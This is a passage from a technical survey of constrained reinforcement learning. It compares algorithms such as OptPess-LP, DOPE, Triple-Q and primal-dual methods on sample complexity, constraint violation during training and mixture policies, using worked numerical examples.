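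Such a policy is often available. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, note that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. The designer can run it and average its cost. By the formula for testing a policy, about 3,700 episodes are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that this average is at most 0.2 below the policy's true expected cost. The designer can then subtract the average and a further 0.2 from the limit. The policy almost certainly leaves at least this much room, so this number can replace $\zeta$ in the settings.

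If no cautious policy is available, an algorithm from the same paper first searches for one by running two learners against each other. One tries to minimise the violation, and the other picks the constraint that the first violates most. Once their guarantees show that the resulting policy leaves enough room, the algorithm stops searching and uses that policy as its safe starting point. The number of episodes the search takes doesn't grow with the length of training. With a single constraint, the second learner has nothing to choose, so the search only has to find a policy that satisfies that constraint with enough room. In the example, this would take on the order of $SAH^3/\zeta^2=25{,}000$ episodes at the best known rate.

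Some online algorithms don't need the value of $\zeta$. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) assumes that $\zeta$ is positive, meaning that some policy leaves room under the limit. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) also allows $\zeta=0$. When the costs come from a fixed distribution, its algorithm keeps both regret and cumulative violation to order $\sqrt K$, even when safe episodes aren't allowed to offset unsafe ones. The bound on the average excess per episode therefore shrinks as training goes on, but never reaches zero.

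A designer who suspects that $\zeta$ is zero has to either accept a guarantee of this kind or raise the limit. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022), which studies learning from data collected by another policy, proves that no method can ensure zero violation when no policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit.

### Computing time

Besides episodes, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues needs computing time for the rounds of multiplier updates before each episode. The number of rounds is of order

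$$\frac{H^4}{\varepsilon^4}=10{,}000\quad\text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H^6}{\zeta^4\varepsilon^2}=62{,}500\quad\text{(strict)}.$$

With $\zeta=0.5$, the strict number rises to 16 million. In each round, backward induction solves an ordinary MDP, which takes about $S^2AH=20{,}000$ multiplications here.

An implementation that repeats the rounds only when the estimated model changes will repeat them at most $SAH\log_2K$ times, which is about 17,000 times for relaxed feasibility and 21,000 for strict. Ignoring constants, a computer that does 10 billion multiplications a second would need about six minutes in the relaxed case and 45 minutes in the strict case. With $\zeta=0.5$ it would need about nine days.

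The error terms in the paper suggest that strict feasibility needs fewer rounds than this. With a multiplier cap of $U$, the rounds leave an error of about $UH/\sqrt T$ in the reward. If $U$ is twice the bound on the optimal multiplier, the error in the cost is at most about $2H/\sqrt T$. The reward error only has to be small compared with $\varepsilon$, and the cost error compared with the tightening. Both conditions hold once $T$ is of order

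$$\frac{H^4}{\zeta^2\varepsilon^2},$$

which is 2,500 in the example and 40,000 with $\zeta=0.5$. The nine days would shrink to about half an hour. The larger number in the theorem corresponds to making $UH/\sqrt T$ itself as small as the tightening, which is more than the reward requires.

Knowing $\zeta$ saves computing time under relaxed feasibility too, although it doesn't reduce the number of episodes. The proof bounds the optimal multiplier by $H/(\zeta+\varepsilon/2)$ before dropping $\zeta$ from the formula. In the example, keeping $\zeta$ lowers the bound from 20 to 4, and capping the multiplier at 4 instead of 20 requires only 1/25 as many rounds.

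Another reason to prefer the strict settings over a relaxed run with a smaller tolerance is that they need fewer rounds. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 in the relaxed formula gives 6.25 million rounds, 100 times the number in the strict theorem, for the same number of episodes.

### Recognising a wrong setting

The designer can detect many wrong settings from quantities the algorithm already computes and a test on fresh episodes. Early in training, the bonuses keep the estimated costs low, so an infeasible limit may go undetected until the agent has collected a lot of data.

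| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplier stays at its cap and the estimated cost stays above the shifted limit $b'$ | The cap is too low, perhaps because $\zeta$ is an overestimate, or no policy meets $b'$ | Minimise the estimated cost alone; if the result is below $b'$, raise the cap |
| The lowest estimated cost is above $b'$ | The shifted limit is infeasible | Use a smaller tightening and more episodes, or raise $b$ |
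| The cost is well below $b$, and a slightly higher $b'$ would bring much more reward | The tightening is too large, probably because $\zeta$ is an overestimate | Lower the value of $\zeta$ and recompute the settings |
| The estimated cost meets $b'$, but the cost on fresh episodes exceeds $b$ | Too few episodes, so the estimates are still too favourable | Continue training |
| The multiplier is still rising in the last round | Too few rounds | Increase $T$ and recompute the step size |
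| The search for $\zeta$ keeps halving its guess | $\zeta$ is zero or very small | Raise $b$ or accept a small excess |

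## Violations during training and inside the returned policy

Testing the finished policy on fresh episodes can show that it keeps its expected cost within the limit, but not how often the agent broke the limit during training. Papers on CMDPs use "zero violation" for several different guarantees, some of which allow thousands of training episodes above the limit.

### Four guarantees with one name

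Write $\pi^k$ for the policy in training episode $k$ and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that the algorithm returns. A claim of zero violation can mean any of the following:

- The returned policy complies, so $V_c^{\hat\pi}\le b$. This is the cost half of strict feasibility.
- The total violation is zero if safe episodes may offset unsafe ones, so $\sum_k (V_c^{\pi^k}-b)\le 0$.
- The total violation without offsetting, $\sum_k (V_c^{\pi^k}-b)_+$, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average excess shrinks towards zero.
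- Every training policy complies. With high probability, $V_c^{\pi^k}\le b$ for all $k$.

The table compares four training runs of 1,000 episodes under a limit of 3. Each run returns the mixture of its training policies.

| Expected cost of the training policies | Cost of the mixture | Total with offsetting | Total without offsetting | Episodes above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at 5 and 500 at 1 | 3 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
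| 10 at 5 and 990 at 2.9 | 2.92 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 at 3.01 | 3.01 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 at 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mixture that gives every training policy the same weight complies if and only if the offset total is zero. Neither condition limits violations earlier in training. If the 500 episodes at cost 5 came first, the offset total would climb to 1,000 and return to 0 only in the last episode. An operator who stopped training halfway would have a mixture with an expected cost of 5.

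A small total doesn't imply compliance even when episodes below the limit can't offset those above it. The run at a constant 3.01 has half the total of the run with ten costly episodes, but it exceeds the limit in every episode and its mixture fails strict feasibility. A total of $V$ still bounds the number of large violations, since at most $V/m$ episodes can exceed the limit by $m$ or more.

If every training policy complies, all the other guarantees hold too. Requiring this stops the agent from following a policy with an expected cost of 5 for hundreds of episodes in a row. But it limits only expected cost, so the fair coin complies even though half of its episodes cost 5.

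### What a mixture policy can hide

Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm returns a mixture of its $K$ training policies, each of which is itself a mixture from the multiplier loop. Only the average over both layers has to meet the limit.

Some policies in the returned mixture exceed the limit because of the multiplier used to produce them. In the two-action example, about half of the rounds produce a policy that always plays action 1. Other policies exceed the limit because they date from early training, when the bonuses kept the estimated cost of every policy close to zero. The bound allows many of these early policies. In the task with 10 steps, $\varepsilon=1$, $\zeta=2$ and 2.5 million episodes, the algorithm tightens the limit by 0.1. If most policies end up 0.1 below the limit, the average still complies even when 49,000 early policies exceed the limit by 5. The operator would then draw one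 of those 49,000 policies in about 2% of episodes.

How often the operator draws from the mixture also matters. Suppose a company installs the alternating mixture from the table's first row on 1,000 robots, and each robot draws one member and keeps it. The fleet's average cost is 3, but about 500 robots have an expected cost of 5 for as long as they run. The guarantee holds for a single robot only if that robot draws again before every episode.

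Removing the members that exceed the limit doesn't work in general, because they may earn most of the reward. In the two-action example, only the policies that always play action 2 would remain, and they earn no reward.

### Replacing the mixture with a single policy

The designer can deploy a single policy instead of a mixture by averaging the occupancy measures of the policies in the mixture. The average determines a policy $\bar\pi$, just as a solution of the linear programme does. This policy has the same expected reward and cost as the mixture.

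Averaging the members' action probabilities instead would give a different policy. Suppose a robot can enter a room, where it can rush at a cost of 1 or move carefully at no cost. One member of the mixture always enters and is always careful. The other enters one time in ten and always rushes. With equal weights, the mixture has an expected cost of 0.05. The averaged policy enters with probability 0.55 and then rushes half the time, so its expected cost is 0.275. The occupancy measures account for how rarely the rushing member enters the room. The mixture is in the room with probability 0.55 and rushes there with probability 0.05, so the converted policy rushes with probability $0.05/0.55=1/11$ once inside, and its expected cost is again 0.05.

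The conversion removes the draw at the start of the episode, so no robot has to follow a bad member for the whole episode. It can also change how much the total cost varies. Suppose the agent in the two-action example could choose again at each of the 10 steps, at a cost of 0.5 for action 1 or 0.1 for action 2. The mixture of "always action 1" and "always action 2" costs 5 in half of the episodes and 1 in the others. The converted policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 at every step, so the average is still 3, but the total exceeds 4 in only 5.5% of episodes and reaches 5 in about one in 1,000.

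In other problems the conversion makes the total cost less predictable. If one member of the mixture incurs a cost of 1 only at the first step and the other incurs it only at the second, the mixture's total cost is always 1. When the state doesn't record what happened at the first step, the converted policy randomizes independently at each step, so its total cost can be 0, 1 or 2.

The conversion doesn't undo the violations that happened during training. It keeps expected cost exactly the same, but only if the designer knows the true transition probabilities. With estimated ones, the average may give some members too much weight in a state and others too little, so the true cost of $\bar\pi$ can differ from the mixture's. The mixture's guarantee therefore doesn't automatically apply to $\bar\pi$, and the designer should test the converted policy on fresh episodes or lower the limit by a margin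 first.

### Zero total violation when safe episodes offset unsafe ones

Liu, Li and Yang control the offset total by tightening the limit by a fixed amount. This suits a run with a target accuracy, but it gives up some reward in every episode, however long training lasts. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, instead shrink the tightening as training goes on. In episode $k$, their algorithm OptPess-PrimalDual lowers the limit by an amount of order

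$$\frac{H^2\sqrt{S^3A}}{\sqrt k}$$

and updates the multiplier once. Over $K$ episodes, these amounts add up to order $\sqrt K$. The learning error grows at the same rate, so with a large enough constant the slack covers it at any length of training. The reward lost to the tightening also grows only like $\sqrt K$.

The learner needs the expected cost $c_0$ of some policy strictly within the limit, but not the policy itself. The resulting bound on the offset total doesn't grow with $K$, though it can be very large. At first, the tightening is so large that the tightened problem may have no solution, and the proof only bounds each episode's violation by $H-b$. This phase lasts on the order of $H^4S^3A/(b-c_0)^2$ episodes, which is 100 million episodes for the task with 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $b-c_0=2$.

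Triple-Q, the algorithm in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also bounds the offset total. It is model-free, which means that it never estimates transition probabilities. Instead it keeps two tables, $Q_r$ and $Q_c$, with estimates of the reward and cost still to come after each action. For the same task these have 2,000 entries, compared with 20,000 transition probabilities in an estimated model. A single number $Z$, called a virtual queue, keeps track of the violation so far. The paper requires a utility of at least some threshold. In terms of cost, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

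$$Q_r(s,a)-\frac{Z}{K^{0.2}}\,Q_c(s,a),$$

so $Z/K^{0.2}$ serves as the Lagrange multiplier. Triple-Q updates $Z$ only after every block of $K^{0.6}$ episodes, which gives the tables time to adjust to the current multiplier. The update adds the amount by which the average estimated cost in the block exceeded a slightly tightened limit, and sets $Z$ to 0 if the result is negative.

The regret is at most of order $H^4\sqrt{SA}\,K^{0.8}/\zeta$. The average shortfall therefore shrinks like $K^{-0.2}$, and halving it takes 32 times as many episodes. The offset total is zero, both in expectation and with high probability, provided that

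$$K\ge\left(\frac{16\sqrt{SAH^6\iota^3}}{\zeta}\right)^5\quad\text{and}\quad K\ge e^{1/\zeta},$$

where $\iota=128\log(\sqrt{2SAH}\,K)$. For the example task with $\zeta=2$, this requires about $10^{56}$ episodes, or $3\times10^{24}$ if one leaves out $\iota$. Triple-Q may keep the total at zero much sooner in practice, but the theorem doesn't apply to any run that someone could carry out.

### Totals without offsetting

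Efroni and colleagues prove that, for algorithms that solve a linear programme before every episode, the total shortfall in reward and the total excess cost both grow at most like $\sqrt K$, even when good episodes can't offset bad ones. For algorithms that update a multiplier from episode to episode, they bound only the totals that allow offsetting. They attribute the difference to the optimisation method and leave open whether a stronger guarantee is possible.

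The two-action example shows where the difference comes from. A linear programme returns a policy that meets the limit in an optimistic estimate of the environment, so the policy's true excess is at most the error of that estimate. These errors shrink as data accumulate. A multiplier method that follows one policy per episode would keep switching between costs of 5 and 1 even if it knew the environment perfectly, because no fixed multiplier singles out the fair coin. More data can't remove this source of violations. (Liu, Li and Yang run the whole multiplier loop before each episode and follow the resulting mixture, so their agent doesn't have this problem in the same form. A bound without offsetting may be within reach for it, but they state only the offset one.)

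The drawback of the linear programme is computing time. OptCMDP, which searches over plausible transition probabilities as well as policies, solves a programme with on the order of $S^2AH$ variables before every episode, or 20,000 in the example task. A variant called OptCMDP-bonus needs only $SAH$, or 1,000, but the term in its bound that doesn't depend on $K$ is larger. Efroni and colleagues expect even the smaller programme to take too much computation when there are many states, which is why the question about multiplier methods matters.

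*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave a first answer with a multiplier method whose regret and violation over $K$ episodes are both of order $\sqrt K$, without letting good episodes offset bad ones. A later paper with the same first author, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024), describes the 2023 method as too slow to compute and proposes one that only has to evaluate the current policy in each episode.

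The 2024 method dampens the oscillation by adding two terms to the problem, both with a small weight $\tau$. One rewards the policy for randomising, in proportion to its entropy, a standard measure of randomness. The other penalises large multipliers. After each episode, the agent shifts probability gradually towards actions with a higher estimated value and updates the multiplier to

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\text{clip}\big[(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k+\eta(\hat V_c^{\pi_k}-b)\big].$$

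In the two-action example, the entropy term makes the agent's choice change smoothly near $\lambda=2.5$ instead of jumping from one action to the other. The policy and the multiplier can then converge, but to a slightly wrong point, because the multiplier stops moving only when $\hat V_c-b=\tau\lambda$. The excess cost is about 0.25 with $\tau=0.1$ and about 0.025 with $\tau=0.01$. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this error but also damps the oscillation less, so the agent has to take smaller steps.

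Balancing these effects leads to a bound of order $K^{0.93}$ on both totals. The average excess per episode shrinks like $K^{-1/14}$, so halving it takes about 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with 4 times for a $\sqrt K$ bound. After a million episodes, $K^{-1/14}$ is still 0.37. The result shows that the agent can't keep violating the limit by a fixed amount in a fixed share of episodes, but the bound is too loose to be useful for a real training run. Müller, Alatur and colleagues describe the theoretical settings as overly pessimistic. They also write that the algorithm requires no prior knowledge of the CMDP, although the settings in their theorem include its Slater constant.

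To make most episodes comply exactly, the designer can lower the limit by a margin $m$. A policy then breaks the true limit only if it exceeds the lowered one by more than $m$. If the total violation over $K$ episodes is of order $K^\alpha$, without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones, a margin of order $K^{(\alpha-1)/2}$ keeps the share of unsafe episodes to the same order as the margin. Ignoring constants, reducing that share to 10% takes 10,000 episodes with a $\sqrt K$ bound and $10^{28}$ with the bound from 2024.

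In simulations, the method does much better than the theory suggests. Müller, Alatur and colleagues compared it with the multiplier method of Efroni and colleagues on randomly generated CMDPs with five states, five actions and five steps. They tried six settings of each algorithm and averaged the totals over five runs. The older method kept oscillating and breaking the limit, while the new one settled down. Changing the learning rate affected the speed of the older method's oscillations but not their size. But with offsetting, the older method had the smaller totals. The settings were hand-picked, and the reward and the constraint were made to conflict because a random constraint would usually be easy to satisfy. The simulations confirm that oscillation can be a problem but don't show how common it is.

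The 2025 algorithm of Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues achieves a bound of order $\sqrt K$ without offsetting when costs come from a fixed distribution. It improves on the 2024 rate and doesn't use a multiplier method.

### Guarantees for the last policy

Deploying the final policy of a training run safely requires a last-iterate guarantee that the shortfall and the excess cost of $\pi^k$ itself go to zero as $k$ grows. An offset total of zero doesn't provide this. In the alternating run, the last policy has a cost of 5 if training stops after an odd number of episodes and 1 if it stops after an even number.

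A bound on violations tells us more about the returned policy when episodes below the limit can't offset those above it. If the average excess per episode is then 0.01, at most 10% of the training policies can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. A designer who picks one of them uniformly at random therefore has at least a 90% chance of an excess below 0.1. The final policy could still exceed the limit by 0.1 or more.

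Müller, Alatur and colleagues prove that when the algorithm can compute any policy's exact reward and cost, the last policy is within $\varepsilon$ on both after order $\varepsilon^{-10}$ updates. Ding and colleagues had earlier covered a similar method with a single constraint. When the agent has to learn the environment, the $K^{-1/14}$ rate also applies to the last policy. This corresponds to order $\varepsilon^{-14}$ episodes, which Tran and colleagues later improved to $\varepsilon^{-6}$.

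### Keeping every training episode within the limit

Without prior knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee that every policy it uses during training satisfies the constraint. Suppose one of two actions costs 5 and the other costs 1, the agent doesn't know which, and the limit on expected cost is 2.9. If action 1 costs 5, the agent may play it with probability at most 0.475, but if action 1 costs 1, the agent must play it with probability at least 0.525, so no policy for the first episode is safe in both cases.

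Methods with this guarantee therefore start from a policy the designer knows to be safe. They overestimate the cost of whatever the agent has rarely tried, and allow a new policy only if its overestimated cost is within the limit. As the agent collects more data, these estimates fall and more policies qualify.

OptPess-LP, the other algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, needs a safe policy $\pi^0$ with a known expected cost $c_0<b$, although an extension drops the requirement to know $c_0$. Before each episode it takes these steps:

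1. Estimate the transitions, rewards and costs from all the data so far. For a combination of state, action and step with $n$ visits, compute the error margin $\beta=\sqrt{\log(16S^2AHK/\delta)/n}$.
2. Add $(1+SH)\beta$ to the estimated cost. With high probability, the estimated total cost of every policy is then at least its true cost.
3. Add a larger multiple of $\beta$ to the estimated reward to encourage exploration.
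4. If the overestimated cost of $\pi^0$ is still at or above the midpoint between $c_0$ and $b$, follow $\pi^0$. Otherwise, use a linear programme to find the policy with the highest estimated reward among those with an overestimated cost of at most $b$.

The true cost of each chosen policy is at most its overestimated cost, and therefore at most $b$. The harder part of the proof is to show that caution doesn't stop the agent from learning. The optimal policy usually looks too costly at first, but a mixture that follows it with a small probability and $\pi^0$ otherwise may qualify. The reward bonus is large enough that the estimated reward of such a mixture is at least the true reward of the optimal policy. The factor in front of $\beta$ is

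$$1+SH+\frac{4H(1+SH)}{b-c_0},$$

which is 4,221 in the example task with $b-c_0=2$, compared with 201 for the cost.

These constants make the agent very cautious. Suppose the run lasts a billion episodes, $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 3 and the safe policy costs 1. The penalty at each step is then about $1{,}200/\sqrt n$. Even if the safe policy takes the same ten actions every time and the agent's estimates of the transitions and costs are accurate, the agent has to repeat those actions for about 150 million episodes before their penalties add up to less than 1. An action it has never tried has a penalty of about 1,200, so at that point the agent may try it in at most one episode in 1,200. After 100 trials the penalty is about 120, so the agent may try the action in at most one episode in 120.

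The method keeps expected cost within the limit by making the agent try unknown actions only rarely. An episode in which it does try one may still have a high cost.

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) also assumes a safe policy with a known cost, but uses tighter error margins. OptPess-LP allows every transition probability the same worst-case error, while DOPE allows unlikely transitions a smaller one. With 20 equally likely next states, the allowed errors add up to about $4.4/\sqrt n$ instead of $20/\sqrt n$, leaving out constants. DOPE is also optimistic in two ways, since it adds a bonus to the reward and searches over plausible transition probabilities for the ones that make the policy look best.

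With this second kind of optimism, a policy may meet the limit under the chosen transition probabilities but break it in the real environment. DOPE's cost penalty therefore has to cover both the error in the costs and the error from using the wrong transition probabilities. Bura and colleagues prove that the penalty is at least as large as the two errors combined, so with probability at least $1-5\delta$ every training policy meets the limit.

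Leaving out terms that don't grow with $K$, the regret bound of OptPess-LP is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}}{b-c_0}\right),$$

which is $\sqrt S$ times that of DOPE. In the example task with $b-c_0=2$, an average shortfall of at most 1 takes 10 billion episodes by the OptPess-LP bound and 500 million by the DOPE bound. The strict bound of Liu, Li and Yang, which permits violations during training, is 2.5 million. The bounds also differ on how long the agent has to follow the safe policy at the start. The leading terms are 200 million episodes for OptPess-LP and 5 million for DOPE.

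Bura and colleagues tested DOPE and OptPess-LP along with OptCMDP, which doesn't try to be safe during training. One environment has three states in a circle. In another, a device streaming media incurs a cost when it uses a fast connection, which it may do at most 5 times in 10 steps on average. Over 20 runs, DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke the limit on expected cost, while OptCMDP broke it substantially. OptCMDP lost the least reward, as expected. DOPE lost more at first and then improved at the predicted rate, but OptPess-LP stayed close to its safe policy for so long that it had hardly begun to improve.

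The experiments support the claim that sharper error margins make safe exploration more practical, at least with 21 states or fewer. However, the starting policy was more favourable than it would be in a real application. Bura and colleagues obtained the safe starting policy by solving the true problem with a limit five times as strict, so the agent began with the best policy at that level of caution. An engineer who doesn't know the environment can't do that and would probably start with a worse policy, such as keeping a robot still. But Bura and colleagues also varied how cautious the starting policy was and found only a moderate effect on regret.

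Zuo and Stradi achieve a better rate, which shows that safety during training doesn't have to take as many episodes as OptPess-LP and DOPE need. All these methods need a safe policy to start with, and more data can't replace it.

| Algorithm | Violation during training | Regret | What the learner needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-PrimalDual | constant, with offsetting | $\sqrt K$ | the cost of some policy strictly within the limit |
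| Triple-Q | 0 with offsetting, for very large $K$ | $K^{0.8}$ | the number of episodes |
| OptCMDP | $\sqrt K$, without offsetting | $\sqrt K$ | nothing, if some policy meets the limit |
| Entropy method of 2024 | $K^{0.93}$, without offsetting | $K^{0.93}$ | the number of episodes and $\zeta$, for the stated settings |
| OptPess-LP and DOPE | none in any episode | $\sqrt K$ | a safe policy and its cost |

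## Several constraints, average reward and large state spaces

The bounds so far assume a single limit, either runs that end or a discounted future, and few enough states to learn about each one separately. Real tasks often break at least one of these assumptions. A delivery robot may have separate limits on collisions and energy use, a server runs indefinitely, and there are more possible camera images than any learner could sample. The amount of data needed changes in each case, but requiring zero violation still multiplies it by about the same factor, the square of the largest possible total cost divided by $\zeta$.

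### Several limits at once

With $M$ limits, the algorithm keeps one multiplier for each cost. In every round it solves an ordinary MDP with the reward $r-\lambda_1c_1-\dots-\lambda_Mc_M$. It then raises the multipliers of the costs that exceeded their limits and lowers the others.

With several constraints, a Slater constant of $\zeta$ means that a single policy stays at least $\zeta$ below every limit. Suppose action 1 has costs of 5 and 1, action 2 has costs of 1 and 5, and both limits are 3. Either limit alone can be met with a margin of 2. But the two costs always add up to 6, so the only policy that meets both limits chooses each action with probability 1/2, which leaves no margin under either. Here $\zeta=0$, so the strict bound is infinite.

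Buckley and colleagues (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, study this problem with a generative model. Writing $H$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$, their bounds are

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{M\,SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\;\text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde O\!\left(\frac{M^3SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right)\;\text{(strict)}$$

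transitions. With $M=1$ these are the bounds of Vaswani and colleagues.

A natural source of the factor $M$ in the relaxed bound is the grid of multipliers. The learner needs accurate estimates for the best policy at every grid point, because the points it will visit aren't known in advance. If one multiplier has 600 million possible values, five multipliers have about $8\times10^{43}$ combinations. The number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations, and that logarithm is five times as large for five multipliers as for one.

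A learner can avoid this growth by requiring accurate estimates for all policies at once. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues take this approach, and their bound grows only with $\log M$, but it contains $S^2A$ instead of $SA$. Ignoring logarithms, their bound is the smaller of the two when there are more limits than states.

The strict bound has a further factor of $M^2$, which comes from allowing each multiplier separately to be as large as $H/\zeta$. Tightening all the limits by $\Delta$ could then lose about $M\Delta H/\zeta$ in reward, so $\Delta$ has to be $M$ times smaller, which requires $M^2$ times as much data.

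This is too pessimistic. Mixing the best policy with one whose costs are at least $\zeta$ below every limit lowers all the costs at once, so the loss is at most $\Delta H/\zeta$, as with a single limit. The designer can therefore run the relaxed algorithm with lowered limits again, setting both the margin and the tolerance to $m=\varepsilon\zeta/(H+\zeta)$ for every limit. The number of samples then has a factor of $M$ instead of $M^3$.

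The table compares the options for five limits with $SA=100$, $H=10$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\zeta=2$. It includes the bound of Bai and colleagues, whose guarantee holds only on average over training runs.

| Method | Leading term | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict algorithm of Buckley and colleagues | $M^3SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | 312.5 million |
| Algorithm of Bai and colleagues | $M\,SAH^6/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | 125 million |
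| Relaxed algorithm of Buckley and colleagues with lowered limits | $M\,SAH^3/m^2$ | 18 million |

The strict lower bound for a single limit still applies, because one can always add limits that no policy could break. This bound doesn't grow with $M$, so it leaves open whether extra limits require more data.

### Average reward over a run that never ends

A server that handles requests for years has no last step, and discounting would make next month's overload count for almost nothing. The natural quantities are the average reward and the average cost per step in the long run:

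$$\rho^\pi=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the same for the cost. Both averages lie between 0 and 1. The accuracy $\varepsilon$ and the Slater constant $\zeta$ are on this scale too, so a $\zeta$ of 0.2 corresponds to 2 over an episode of 10 steps.

Without a horizon, the difficulty depends on how long the effects of a single step last. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* measures this with two quantities. One is a bound on the bias span, written $W$ here to avoid confusion with the horizon (the paper calls it $H$). The bias of a state is the total reward a policy collects from there beyond its long-run average, and the span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. $W$ bounds the span for every deterministic policy, for both the reward and the cost.

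For example, a machine might earn 1 per step while it works and 0 while it is broken, and switch between the two states with probability 1% at each step. Its long-run average is 0.5 wherever it starts. But a machine that starts out working collects 50 more in total than one that starts out broken, so the bias span is 50.

The other quantity is the transient time $B$, which bounds the expected time until a policy reaches the states it will keep returning to. A machine that leaves its start-up phase with probability 1% per step, and never goes back, has a transient time of 100 steps.

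The bounds for a generative model are

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\;\text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right)\;\text{(strict)}$$

transitions. With $SA=100$, $B+W=50$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.2$, they are 500,000 and 12.5 million. The ratio is 25, as in the episodic task with $H=10$ and $\zeta=2$.

The bounds grow in proportion to $W$ instead of $W^2$ because large jumps in bias are rare. In the machine example, a transition can change the bias by 50, but the machine changes state only once in 100 steps on average. The variance of the next state's bias is therefore $0.01\cdot0.99\cdot50^2\approx25$, far below $50^2=2{,}500$. For any policy that keeps returning to all its states, the long-run average of this variance is at most $W$.

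The algorithm treats the endless run as a discounted one with a discount factor very close to 1. For relaxed feasibility it sets

$$1-\gamma=\frac{\varepsilon}{16(B+W)},$$

which gives an effective horizon of 8,000 steps in the example. The discounted average then differs from the long-run average by at most $\varepsilon/16$. For strict feasibility the error has to be smaller by another factor of about $\zeta$, and the effective horizon rises to 320,000 steps.

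Inserting this discount factor into the relaxed bound of Vaswani and colleagues would not be enough. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the average is an error of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted total, so their bound becomes

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon^2}=\frac{16\,SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

To remove the extra $1/\varepsilon$, the proof has to use the fact that the variances stay near $B+W$ even though the effective horizon is much longer.

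The ICLR 2026 version of *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* states both upper bounds without an assumption for this step. What appears to be a revised version adds a condition that limits the discounted variances of every deterministic policy. The condition is plausible because it resembles the property that holds for the long-run average, but the revised theorems assume it.

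The versions also differ on the lower bound. The ICLR version claims $\tilde\Omega(SA(B+W)/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2))$ for every algorithm. The revised version proves the $W$ term for every algorithm, including those that choose queries based on earlier results, but proves the $B$ term only for algorithms that sample every state and action equally often. The paper's own algorithm samples this way, so the lower bound shows that its analysis is nearly tight. A learner that concentrates its queries on the actions it is unsure about might still need less data when $B$ is much larger than $W$.

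To prove the part with $W$, the paper places small three-state machines at the leaves of a branching tree. The agent stays in each machine for a time of order $D$, where $D$ limits how long it takes to travel between any two states, and the bias span is of the same order. In one variant of the problem, a single action has a transition probability that differs by about $\varepsilon\zeta/D$. A good policy within the limit must spend more than two-thirds of its time on a certain action in the base problem and less than two-thirds in the variant. By the same calculation as in the discounted proof, telling the two problems apart takes about

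$$\frac{1/D}{(\varepsilon\zeta/D)^2}=\frac{D}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

queries for each of about $SA$ candidates.

The guarantee covers a mixture policy, which is a bigger drawback here than in the episodic setting. In an endless run, the agent draws a policy from the mixture only once, so a server that draws one that exceeds the limit will keep exceeding it permanently.

The designer also has to supply upper bounds on $B$ and $W$, which the algorithm uses to set the discount factor. Overestimating $B+W$ by a factor of 10 multiplies the data required by 10. Computing time is a more serious obstacle. With the settings in the revised version, the example needs up to 324 million rounds of multiplier updates under relaxed feasibility and about 260 billion under strict feasibility.

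### Large state spaces with linear features

All the bounds above contain $SA$, so they are useless for a task with billions of states. To do better, the learner must be able to apply what it learns in one state to others. The simplest assumption that allows this is that $d$ known features describe every state and action, and that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in them:

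$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_i(s').$$

If the features are non-negative and add up to 1, taking action $a$ in state $s$ is equivalent to picking one of $d$ fixed distributions, the $i$-th with known probability $\phi_i(s,a)$, and drawing the next state from it. The learner only has to find the expected value of the next state under each of the $d$ distributions.

Xingtu Liu (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, proves upper bounds of

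$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2H^4}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\;\text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2H^6}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right)\;\text{(strict)}$$

transitions from a generative model, again with $H=1/(1-\gamma)$. Neither contains the number of states or actions. With a million states, 10 actions, 50 features, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the relaxed bound is 25 million transitions, compared with 10 billion for the method that treats every state separately. The comparison reverses when $d^2H$ exceeds $SA$, so features don't help in a small problem.

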